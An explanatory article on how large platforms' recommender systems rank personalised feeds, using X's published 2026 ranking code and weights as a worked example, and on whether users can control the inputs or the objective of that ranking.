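# Learned ranking and personalisation on large platforms, and users' control over what is optimised

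## What is a personalised feed, and what would it mean to control one?

A feed is the ordered stream of posts, videos, songs, news stories or products that an app shows a user. On most large platforms, software called a recommender system selects and orders these items separately for each person, so two people who open the same app at the same moment will usually see different things. Choosing items for a person based on data about them is called personalisation.

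Recommender systems are used well beyond social media. They pick films on Netflix, products on Amazon, playlists on Spotify and articles in Google Discover, a news product that Google promotes to more than three billion mobile users, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. One app may run many such systems. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers, gives the examples of ads, comment sections, suggested accounts, notifications and the video that plays next.

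These systems learn mostly from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives an example of how this can go wrong. A user's friend is being tested for a serious illness, and during the two-week wait for results the user watches explainer videos about the disease and opens headlines about new treatments. The friend turns out to be fine and the user loses interest in the subject, but the illness videos may keep coming because the user had behaved just like someone who wanted them. People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it scares them or because they want to check a claim in it, and watch time alone doesn't reliably show which.

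Researchers distinguish a stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked, from a revealed preference, which is what an observer infers they want from their behaviour. In the example, the revealed preference is for illness videos, but the person would have stated a different preference if asked after the results came in. Calling a preference "revealed" assumes that behaviour shows what a person wants, when the same data could equally be called engagement. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a mathematical study of users who act together to steer a recommender system, works with a table of "revealed preferences" and notes that platforms usually infer such ratings from watch time, views, likes and comments.

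Surveys and behaviour can support different conclusions even on a simple matter such as advertising. The US District Court for the District of Columbia considered both in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US government's antitrust case against the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In one Instagram survey, the top two complaints were about seeing too many ads. Facebook had also withheld ads from a small group of users, who spent only 7% more time on the platform. The judge concluded from this that people prefer fewer ads, but only slightly. Someone who trusted the survey more would conclude that the dislike is stronger. Time spent measures how much ads drive people away, and people can strongly dislike ads and still stay.

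### From time order to learned ranking

Online shops used recommender systems before social networks did. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Both used the simple technique of recommending what other buyers of the same item had also bought. Social platforms took another decade to make such systems central.

Facebook released its News Feed on 5 September 2006, and an uproar followed (Fortune, 2016). The company apologised and added privacy settings that let users choose what their friends would see. It did not let anyone switch the feed off (Privacy International, *Facebook introduces News Feed*).

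By 2010 Facebook was ordering the feed with EdgeRank, a formula that engineers had written by hand. It scored each post by how close the user seemed to be to the poster, by the type of post (photos counted for more than text) and by its age, with the result that posts appeared roughly from newest to oldest. Facebook then replaced EdgeRank with a machine-learning system, as MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* reported; Piccardi and Saveski (2025), in a university tutorial, date the company's algorithmic feed to 2011. The machine-learning system could work out from past behaviour whether to rank photos above text, without engineers having to decide, and could reach a different answer for each user.

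Companies defended the change by pointing to the volume of posts. In 2013 a typical Facebook user had about 1,500 possible stories a day, and the system inserted about 300 of them into the feed, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*. When Instagram gave up time order in 2016, it said that people missed 70% of their feeds on average. It promised in *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) that all the posts would still be there in a different order, but posts ranked low may still go unseen if most people stop scrolling a third of the way down. Twitter also switched in 2016, and Reddit followed in 2021.

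There was a commercial reason too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Several of these platforms had kept some users on a nearly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back.

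All these feeds still consisted mainly of accounts that the user had chosen to follow. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, instead has a For You page that draws on videos from anyone and picks them by predicting, from the user's behaviour, what that person will most want to see next. Users spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok on this page. Meta copied the format with its short videos, called Reels, which have displaced much of the original product. According to the court's figures, Americans now spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. The government wants an appeals court to revive the case, and Meta has cited similar figures there, with friends' posts making up less than 15% of what users see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*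 (2026).

The court attributed this to several causes besides TikTok. Smartphones spread, mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, and the software got much better at finding videos to suit each user. Friend lists became outdated. People also began sharing more in private messages, so the apps had fewer friends' posts to show.

As a side effect, the shift to strangers' videos weakened users' control over their feeds. Users have strong control over a feed of followed accounts because they can remove someone by unfollowing them. Whom they follow has very little effect on a feed of strangers' videos, where the ranking determines nearly everything they see.

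### Where the goal comes in

A company may want revenue, contented users and perhaps some civic good. These goals don't help a computer choose which video to show someone, because nobody can trace the long-run effect of so small a choice. Engagement does help, because the system can immediately record whether the user watched or skipped each item. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore treats engagement as a proxy for what companies ultimately want. Saying that a platform "optimises for engagement" is still vague, because people set goals for such a system at three separate layers.

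The prediction model, at the bottom, is a learned model that estimates how likely a user is to take each action on an item. Someone has to choose what it predicts. In the illness example, it might estimate the chance that the user will like the next explainer and how many minutes they will watch. Companies can also train a model on survey answers, for instance to "is this post worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said they already used surveys about single items. The model only makes estimates, so even a correct prediction that the worried user will watch a video to the end doesn't settle whether the app should show it.

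A company uses its ranking formula to decide how much each prediction counts. The formula combines the predictions into one score per item, usually by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Changing the formula can change which items rank highest even if users' tastes stay the same. Until 2012, for example, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and the site filled with lurid thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time, which gives almost no credit for a click followed by a quick exit.

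The product metric sits above both and is the figure by which a company judges a change to the system. Engineers try a new formula on some users, compare them with the rest and keep the change or drop it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish launch tests of a week or two from comparisons over six to twelve months with users who never received the change. They also separate out topline figures, such as daily users or revenue, that a team or the whole company works towards. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, TikTok's two key metrics are time spent and retention (whether people keep coming back), while its models predict likes, comments and viewing. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that such metrics appeal to companies that depend on advertising because they measure the attention a company can sell.

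The product metric can override good results at the other two layers. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that Facebook staff asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict the "bad" answers and moved such posts down the feed. Objectionable posts became less visible, as the team had hoped, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a milder version, which demoted more posts but each of them less strongly. The company approved this version, which left more objectionable material in people's feeds but did not reduce visits. A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but the team wrote in its summary that it tried something else because visits had dropped.

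How long a company waits before it reads the metric also matters. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, it had risen above that of users without the change. A company that judged by watch time and stopped the test at three weeks might well have rejected the change.

### Input control and objective control

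Suppose the user whose friend turned out to be healthy now asks the app for less illness content. In a simplified example with invented figures, the app ranks items by expected minutes of viewing, and the candidates are an illness explainer at 3 minutes, a clip of a motorway crash at 2.5, and a local newspaper's report about a school at 1. The request removes the explainer or pushes it down, so the crash clip moves to the top. The app has done what the user asked, but it still ranks items by expected minutes of viewing. If the problem was that alarming videos hold this person's attention, it remains, because the crash clip is alarming too.

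The request is an input control, which changes the information the system has about a user or the items it may show. Following, muting, blocking, choosing topics and clearing a viewing history are also input controls. An objective control changes what the ranking formula rewards. If the user could tell the app to give a predicted "worth my time" rating more weight than minutes of viewing, the school report might come first, and the illness videos could move down the feed even if nobody had mentioned illness. Switching to a non-personalised feed, which is ordered without a profile of the user and often simply by time, is cruder than either because it drops the formula altogether.

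Descriptions of user settings often don't separate the data a ranking system receives from how it uses them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute counts "user controls" as signals, the data that go into ranking, but its examples range from blocking an account to changing how posts are ranked. Blocking an account adds a fact about the user, while changing how posts are ranked alters what the system does with all such facts.

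Some small systems let users control both the inputs and the objective. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user can mark an item "don't recommend again", which is an input control, and can also switch between two ranking objectives, one based on personalisation alone and one that gives 60% of the feed to a spread of genres. MySky, which has more than 60,000 daily users, is a feed that the researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built for the social network Bluesky. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show that one set of its sliders controls only where posts come from, while another changes the objective by setting how far the ranking favours "engaging" or "constructive" posts.

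Requests typed in ordinary language are harder to place. Facebook began to accept them in October 2026, and Meta says that it combines them with existing signals. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), a research design for such a system, makes the combination explicit:

score = base score + *w* × *v*

The base score is the platform's usual one, which combines revealed preferences with other signals. The term *v* estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given what they typed, and *w* is the weight on that estimate. Adding this term changes the platform's formula, and a request can cover much more than topics. A user might ask for calmer videos, or for ones that teach something. Typing a request therefore comes close to objective control, but whoever sets *w* decides how much the request counts. If *w* is small, two weeks of watching illness videos can outweigh a typed request to stop showing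 them. *CTRL-Rec* leaves *w* to the platform, "or potentially even the user", and only in the second case would the user directly control part of the objective.

Even then, the company would choose the product metric. A user who could set every weight in the formula would have no say in whether the company judges the feature by satisfaction or by daily visits, and so no say in whether it keeps the feature after the first test. A user's control therefore depends on who sets each of the three layers, and who can see and change it. On the large platforms, the company sets all three. Stray and DiResta write that users there can usually neither inspect the system's priorities nor change them, and can only give it signals and hope it responds.

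## How does the system find posts and predict what you will do with them?

In 2023, X, then called Twitter, became the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in much detail, as Bekavac and Mayer note in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). X published a largely new system in January 2026 and has added to it since, most heavily on 13 August, when it released the code that trains and runs its ranking model. Anyone can now follow a request through the published code from the moment a user opens the app, although outsiders can't confirm that X runs exactly this code.

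When someone opens the For You tab, the software first loads what X has recorded about them, such as the accounts they follow and the posts they recently liked, answered or shared. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that accompanies the code. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, a pair of machine-learned models, searches everyone else's posts. According to Antipov's Russian news report on the release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), the code has since August also included SimClusters, an older source of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In the 2025 version of the code, SimClusters sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities.

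Next, the software fetches details of each candidate (its text, its author, the length of any video), then filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts with muted words. Blocking and muting therefore take effect before any model makes a prediction, so they don't depend on a model learning what the user meant. Antipov gives the age limit for posts as 48 hours, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, found that it depends on where the post came from.

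Phoenix then predicts what the user would do with each remaining post, and a formula combines the predictions into one score per post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the system starts with a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. It keeps 15 extra because a final round of checks for spam, violence and similar content may remove some of the 50.

### Matching people to posts

Phoenix uses embeddings to cut millions of posts to a thousand or so without examining each one closely. An embedding is a list of numbers, also called a vector, that represents a post or a person. Training adjusts the numbers until people's vectors lie close to those of the posts they respond to. X has released a smaller version of the model it runs. The released version's vectors have 128 numbers according to xAI's *Phoenix*, the guide to that part of the code, but 256 according to the main guide.

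Engineers call this design a two-tower model because two separate networks produce the vectors. One turns a person's profile and recent history into a user vector *u*, and the other turns each post into an item vector *v*. The score for the pair is their dot product, which multiplies the numbers position by position and adds up the results:

*u* · *v* = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …

Suppose that the vectors had only two numbers, and that the first happened to track football and the second baking. (In a real system the individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.) A user who watches a lot of football and a fair amount of baking might have the vector *u* = (0.8, 0.6). Four posts would then score as follows:

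| Post | *v* | *u* · *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Video about pies sold at football grounds | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Match highlights | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| Bread recipe | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 |
| Tax explainer | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.64 − 0.36 = −1.00 |

If there is room for two posts, the system keeps the pies and the highlights. It drops the bread recipe, even though this person watches baking videos, and its first choice mixes two interests that the person may never have wanted combined. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which is from TikTok and unrelated to X, identifies this as the method's main weakness. A single user vector can end up between several interests, so the system misses some relevant items and retrieves irrelevant ones. Some systems give each user several vectors, but engineers then have to fix the number in advance, even though people differ in how many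 interests they have.

To train the towers, engineers usually take an item that the user did respond to and set it against others drawn at random. The TikTok report gives the standard formula for the probability that the model assigns to the right item:

*p* = exp(*u*·*v*/τ) / [exp(*u*·*v*/τ) + Σ exp(*u*·*v*′/τ)]

*v* is the item the user chose, each *v*′ is one of the random others, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model separates them. If our user chose the bread recipe, the only alternative was the pie video and τ is 1, then *p* is about 0.41. Training raises *p* by moving *u* and the recipe's vector closer together and *u* and the pie video's vector further apart. Using random items is a weakness, because the user may never have seen them and might have liked some of them.

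The outputs of the two towers are combined only in the dot product, so X can compute the post vectors ahead of time and compute only the user's vector when a request arrives. Comparing that vector with every post would still take a lot of computation. The demonstration that X released contains about 537,000 posts, covering only sports over six hours. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search. In one common version, the software sorts the item vectors into groups in advance, finds the groups nearest to *u* and compares *u* only with their members. This is much faster than a full comparison, but it sometimes misses one of the best matches.

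*A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X builds the user vector from both the user's recent history and a lasting representation of them. Someone who changes what they like and share should see the candidate posts change, but part of the system's description of them will change more slowly.

### Predicting many actions at once

The dot product is accurate enough to choose a thousand posts but too crude to rank them. Phoenix ranks them with a transformer that xAI adapted from Grok-1, one of its language models. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, processes a sequence and uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much each element should draw on each of the others. The elements are pieces of words in a chatbot, but in Phoenix they are a user, the posts in that user's history and the candidate posts. Each post in the history comes with its author, what the user did with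 it and where in the app they did it. The small released version takes in 127 past posts and 64 candidates at a time.

For each candidate post, the model outputs a separate probability for each action. The main guide lists 15 actions. Most are things X would like people to do, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video or following the author. The other four, pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting, are signs of displeasure. The small model has 19 actions, and by August the full system was making about 60 predictions, some of them quantities such as the number of seconds a person will spend on the post. For the bread recipe, the output might include a 4% chance of a like, a 0.3% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report (these figures are invented). The probabilities needn't add up to 100%, because a person can take several actions or none.

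Predicting each action separately lets the system distinguish posts that a single "relevance" score would treat as the same, such as one that people like without replying and one that they argue under. But a high predicted chance of a reply doesn't indicate whether the reply will be friendly.

In an ordinary transformer, every element of the sequence can draw on every other. X blocks this between candidate posts, so each one can draw on the user and the history but not on the other posts in its batch. The bread recipe therefore gets the same score whichever 63 other posts go through the model with it, and X can store that score and reuse it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. If the user refreshes the feed within that time and at least 500 are available, X skips the normal search and scoring and ranks from the stored posts.

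The drawback is that the model can't take repetition into account. Ten nearly identical clips of the same goal would all receive high scores, even though most people lose interest after the second. After scoring, X applies rules that push down similar posts and repeated authors.

### Learning from behaviour that the feed has shaped

Users' actions serve as the labels for the training data, so the platform doesn't need to hire anyone to label it. The platform shows a post, records what the person did, and adjusts the model so that its next prediction would be closer. The usual measure of error for one action is −log(*p*) if the person took the action and −log(1 − *p*) if they did not, where *p* is the predicted probability of the action. If the model predicted a 4% chance of a like, the error is about 3.2 when the person likes the post and 0.04 when they don't. Training on a very large number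 of cases moves the predicted probabilities towards the observed frequencies. X trains continuously on live data, so its model changes slightly from day to day.

The platform has to decide which records count. According to comments in X's code, as described by Antipov, a report or block affects ranking only if the post reached that person in their home feed. If members of a group chat share a link, open the post directly and all report it, their reports should not have the same effect. This makes it harder to use mass reporting to push someone's posts down the ranking.

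A more general difficulty is position bias. People are more likely to see posts at the top of a feed, so they respond to them more, whatever the posts are. Suppose everyone sees the first post and 5% click on it, while only a fifth of people scroll down to the thirtieth post and 10% of those click. The thirtieth post's click rate across all users is then 2%. A model trained on these raw figures will rate it below the first, although people who saw it were twice as likely to click. Engineers can correct for this by estimating the share of people who see each position and dividing the click rate by that share (2% divided by 0.2 gives 10%). The most reliable way to estimate that share is to shuffle some feeds at random, but this makes the service worse for the people who receive them.

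Feedback loops are harder to correct because the missing evidence was never collected. A system that always shows the post with the highest estimated chance of a like tends to correct its overestimates, but it may never correct its underestimates. For example, a user might like one in ten football posts and one in ten baking posts, while the model correctly estimates 10% for football but only 8% for baking. The system then shows football and collects no evidence from this user about baking, so the baking estimate stays at 8%. If the model had overrated baking instead, the system would have shown baking posts, recorded the weak response and lowered the estimate.

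The loop also runs through the user's history, which the model takes as input and which partly determines the user vector. That history records what the user did with posts the system selected. In the illness example, each video watched would bring more such videos into the candidate pool, and watching those would add further evidence of interest to the history.

These loops make it hard to say how much any one change to the ranking affects what people see. In 2023 Twitter's formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warns that this doesn't necessarily mean two to four times the reach. A higher score puts a post in front of more people, whose reactions change later predictions, so the final effect could be smaller or larger than the multiplier. Measuring it requires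 an experiment, which only the company could run.

### New users, new posts and exploration

New users and new posts have no record to learn from. For new users, platforms rely on what the users declare. X's code loads the topics they have followed and any starter packs, which are ready-made lists of accounts. It also has an option, off by default, that removes almost all posts by strangers from new users' feeds until the system has learned more about those users.

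New posts are a problem for a different reason. The small version of Phoenix uses a post's ID number to look up its vector in a table with a million rows. There are far more posts than rows, so the software uses two functions, each of which turns the ID into a row number. Two posts may share one row but will seldom share both. A post published a minute ago starts with rows that other posts have shaped, and the model has little information about it except the author.

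The remedy is exploration, which means showing some items to learn about them rather than because they have the best score. In the August code, X could lift one post at a time to around the 15th or 16th place in a feed if the author had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 1,000 views. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the latest code, by December the limit on followers had risen to 50,000 and X tried new posts only on people who read the post's language. A poor post does little harm halfway down the feed, but fewer people scroll that far, so X also learns less from showing a post there.

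The code also contains a more systematic method, again off by default. Engineers call it a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machines in the textbook version of the problem. If one new post has 2 likes from 10 views and another has 150 from 1,000, the first has the higher rate, at 20% against 15%. But ten views are too few to estimate it well, and its true rate could easily be 5% or 40%. The method draws a random plausible rate for each post and shows the post with the higher value. Posts with few views get a chance because their plausible range is wide, and they lose it as views accumulate unless they do well.

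### Recommendation as sequence generation

A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. Since 2024, several companies have built recommender systems that treat a person's actions the same way. The field calls them generative recommenders, although most of them don't create content and only predict which existing item will come next.

Many later models start from Meta's HSTU, from 2024. According to *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), which uses HSTU in its experiments, the model differs from an ordinary transformer by taking account of the time between two actions as well as their order, and by dropping softmax, a step that rescales attention so that the shares add up to one. After softmax, a person who watched 100 baking videos out of 200 looks much like someone who watched one out of two. HSTU preserves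 the difference, and so records how strong an interest is.

Companies have since put much of their effort into making such models larger. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) presents a successor, ULTRA-HSTU, that reads histories of 16,000 actions. The paper reports that the model scales 5 times as efficiently in training and 21 times as efficiently in use, and that it now runs in a large commercial system. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) gives companies a clear reason to continue. It reports that each doubling of the computing power used for Meta's ad-ranking model brings about the same further gain in accuracy at predicting what people will do with ads.

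Longer histories also affect users' control. If a model reads 127 past posts, the illness videos drop out of its input after 127 newer ones. If it reads 16,000 actions, they could stay there for months. The model may learn to give old actions less weight, but the user can't tell whether it has.

In 2025, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou introduced OneRec, which uses one model to both retrieve and rank videos, whereas X does this in two stages. Each video has a short series of codes, and similar videos have similar codes. The model recommends a video by generating its codes one after another, much as a chatbot generates text. Kuaishou followed OneRec with OneRec-V2 and OpenOneRec later in 2025, and with OneMall, for online shopping, in 2026.

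Systems that write codes can represent several separate interests, which a single user vector can't. But according to TikTok's report, squeezing a video into a few codes loses detail, and writing codes one at a time is slow. X-Rec instead starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a point among the item vectors. It can do this several times for the same user. For the football and baking fan, one point might be near the match highlights and another near the bread recipe. In TikTok's tests, X-Rec found relevant items about as well as the code-writing method and handled 3.46 times as many requests in the same time.

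The results with real users were much more modest. TikTok added X-Rec as one more source of candidates for a single type of content. Engagement with that content rose by 4.15%, while overall engagement rose by 0.0111%. Most of the gain was confined to that type of content, though a platform of TikTok's size may well consider the overall increase worthwhile.

X-Rec only finds candidates, so a separate step still ranks them, as at X. If one model both chooses and orders the items, as in a system like OneRec, there may be no list of weights that a user, or even an engineer, could adjust. The company then has to build its goals into the training, for example by rewarding the model for recommendations that people watch for longer. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors that the company is "working on merging LLMs [large language models] with the recommendation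 systems" behind its apps and ads.

### Explaining a result

An engineer could say exactly why a post came first under Facebook's hand-written EdgeRank. Twitter's 2023 system was far more complicated, with "hundreds of hand-engineered features", according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. A feature is a single fact given to the model, such as the number of times the user has replied to the author. Learned models combined these facts, so even then nobody could fully explain a score, though each fact had a name. xAI states that the present system has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and relies on the user's history of actions.

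The paid blue checkmark shows how learned models make ranking harder to explain. In 2023 the code multiplied a subscriber's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else, so anyone who read it could tell how much the subscription added. Bekavac and Mayer found that by 2025 those multipliers no longer ran and the author's verification status had become one input to a learned model. The code showed that the model used the status, but not whether it raised or lowered the score. The effect is even harder to trace in Phoenix, which learns a vector for each author. If subscribers' posts tend to get a different response, those vectors may come to reflect it even if the model never receives the subscription status. Removing that input would therefore not prove that the checkmark had stopped affecting scores.

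Someone with access to the model can still test the effect of the illness videos by deleting them from a history, running the model again and seeing which posts move. X scores each candidate separately, so a change in a post's score can't come from the other candidates, which makes the results easier to interpret. Outsiders can do some of this testing too. X says that parts of the ranking system can run outside the company, as Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub*. The small version of Phoenix accepts any history that a user writes into it. These tests can show that the illness videos made a difference, but they can't express the reason as a rule that a person could check, and the small model may not react as the full one does.

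Engineers at X have meanwhile kept adding rules by hand. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the algorithm had not taken into account whether two users follow each other. This made friends' replies hard to find, and the replies under a post felt like a battlefield full of strangers, according to IT之家's *X平台官宣调整推荐算法* (2026). The code that X published in May already fetched a score for mutual follows, so the information may have been available but had little effect. X then changed the ranking so that people see more from those who follow them back. Bier could explain this change to users in a sentence, which nobody can do for most of what the model has learned.

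## How do predictions become one score, and who sets the weights?

After Phoenix has made its predictions, X has about 60 numbers for each post but needs a single one to sort by. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Each *p* is the predicted probability that this user will take one action on the post, such as liking it, and each *w* is the weight for that action. X described its score as a weighted combination of this kind in May 2026 and published the weights in August. Other companies use similar formulas. In a TikTok document that the New York Times obtained in 2021, the score is a sum of predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time, each multiplied by a value that TikTok sets.

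Engineers can check the probabilities against what people do. If the model gives a thousand posts a 4% chance of a like, about 40 of them should get one. They can't check a weight this way, because nothing in the data shows whether a reply should count five or twenty times as much as a like. Someone at the company has to choose the weight, or choose the goal a computer should aim for when it sets the weight.

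### X's weights in August 2026

Antipov and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* both took their figures from the code that X released on 13 August. These are the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to the post | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open the post | 0.4 |
| Click a link to another site | 0.2 |
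| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

A few terms use quantities instead of probabilities. On X, each predicted second that the user spends on the post adds 0.004 to the score, so 125 seconds add as much as a like with a predicted probability of 100%.

The formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has received. The weight for a report is 468 times the weight for a like, but a report is on average less than a thousandth as likely as a like. For an average post, the report term therefore subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. On 14 August, after people had begun repeating that one report cancels out 468 likes, X added a note to the code explaining why this is wrong.

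If every action had the same weight, rare actions would hardly affect the score. According to Twitter's 2023 documentation, the weights were initially set so that each action contributed about the same amount on average. If people like 4% of the posts they see and reply to 0.2%, for instance, the reply weight has to be 20 times the like weight.

A weight also reflects how much the company wants people to take an action. An outsider would need to know how often people take each action to separate this from the effect of rarity. For example, X's weight for a block is smaller than its weight for "not interested", although blocking someone seems more drastic. Blocks may be more common than one would think, or X may have found that people block an author because of a quarrel rather than a bad post.

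The following example uses X's weights with invented probabilities. Post A is a photo of a friend's new kitchen, and Post B is an opinion about cyclists that people tend to argue with.

| Action | Weight | Probability, A | Adds to A | Probability, B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
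| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.022 | 0.001 | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00002 | −0.005 | 0.00005 | −0.012 |
| **Score** | | | **0.069** | | **0.155** |

Post B scores more than twice as high as post A, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to press "not interested". Its whole lead comes from the 3% chance of a reply. Without the reply terms, A would score 0.044 and B only 0.005. If X cut the reply weight from 5 to 1 and the predictions stayed the same, A would score 0.049 and B 0.035, so A would rank above B. The two posts would tie at a reply weight of about 1.5.

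X has changed some of the weights since August. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two changes to the algorithm, which Tom's Guide presented in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. The formula still rewarded likes and replies in December, according to Mick's reading of the code. The weights for copied links, blocks, mutes and reports were the same as in August, but the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps, one of them in mid-October.

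Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. The weight of "not interested" rose relative to those of a reply and a copied link, but it fell from 86 to 79 times that of a like, because the like weight rose faster. Mick's conclusion that "not interested" now counts more heavily against a post is therefore only partly right. In the example, if the reply weight is still 5, the December figures would give Post A 0.083 and Post B 0.151, so B would still come first, but by a smaller margin.

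### Adjustments after the sum

X changes the scores several more times before it fills the feed. If a post's negative terms outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below the scores of all posts with a positive total.

It then reduces the scores of repeated authors. The first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit a simple rule:

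multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where *k* is the number of posts by the same author that rank higher. The multiplier never falls below a quarter, so a prolific author loses ground without disappearing. If the author of Post B had written three posts with the same predictions, they would score 0.155, 0.097 and 0.068, and the third would come just below the kitchen.

X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Post B's score would fall to 0.116 if the user didn't follow its author, which is still well above post A's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X applies the same reduction to replies and reposts by accounts the user does follow, so only those accounts' original posts are exempt.

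The next step reduces repetition, which Phoenix can't detect because it scores each post separately. From roughly the 150 highest-scoring posts, the software picks a set that score well but aren't too similar, so it may leave out a near-copy of a popular clip. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance. At 1, only the scores count, and X uses 0.65. The software then sorts the chosen posts by score.

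In the last step, X's software divides the ranked posts into those that are safe to show beside an advertisement and those that aren't, and it may move posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable ones. A post can therefore end up higher or lower in a user's feed for reasons unrelated to that user's interests. X also reserves the sixth place in the feed for suggested accounts.

Ads have their own ranking formula. Meta tells advertisers that it ranks ads by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance of the action the advertiser wants, then adding a term for the ad's quality. The bid acts as a weight on that estimate, and the advertiser sets it.

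### How companies choose weights

Companies mostly choose weights by A/B test, giving new weights to one random group of users and comparing the product metric with that of another random group on the current weights. Twitter said in its 2023 documentation that it had adjusted its original weights from time to time to improve such metrics.

The differences are usually tiny, so the groups have to be very large. Suppose that people spend 30 minutes a day in an app on average, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes (both figures are invented). With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

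30 × √(2/*n*) minutes

To detect a change of 0.1%, which is 0.03 minutes, the company needs a standard error of about half that, which requires about 8 million people in each group. Engineers can reduce this number by adjusting for how much each person used the app before the test. Even so, only a large platform can tune its weights this finely, and it can try many small changes that no user would notice.

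With dozens of weights, no team can test every combination. YouTube engineers wrote in 2019 that they tuned theirs by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction. Their formula multiplied the predictions instead of adding them, and the weights set how strongly each one counted. Facebook researchers described a more automatic method in 2017. Software proposes several sets of weights, tests them on groups of users and uses the results to choose what to test next. With that method, perhaps nobody at the company picks a particular weight, but people still choose the metric the software optimises and the limits it must stay within.

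X seems to do at least some of its tuning by hand. The first two increases in its "not interested" weight were exactly 10% each, and the latest was almost exactly 5%. A computer search would be unlikely to produce such round steps.

Some companies also keep a holdout group of users who go without a change for months, to catch effects that build up slowly. X's code contains a variant that sorts each pair of a post and a viewer into one of 100 fixed groups. For pairs in some of those groups, X could withhold the post from the viewer and measure the difference. By default, the share withheld is zero.

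Neither method deals well with effects on the people who write posts. If a new weight brings an author more replies, the author may post more often, and users in both test groups will see the extra posts. Comparing the groups then misses part of the effect. *Producer Engagement* analyses an experiment that increased the engagement some users received. Most didn't significantly change their behaviour, but some posted much more, spent more time on the platform and engaged more with other people's posts. A company might therefore give replies a high weight because they bring some authors back, even if readers gained nothing from them.

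Revenue usually affects the weights of ordinary posts through the choice of metric, since companies that sell advertising favour metrics of attention. It can also affect how much a company values actions that take people off the platform. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) recounts an argument about this between the statistician Nate Silver and Nikita Bier, then X's head of product. The New York Times had posted a link to a report on Iran for its 53 million followers, and after 45 minutes the post showed 94 likes. Bier answered that the article was behind a paywall and that content few users can get value from "will organically rank lower". Silver replied that nothing about it was organic, because Bier's team had made deliberate choices.

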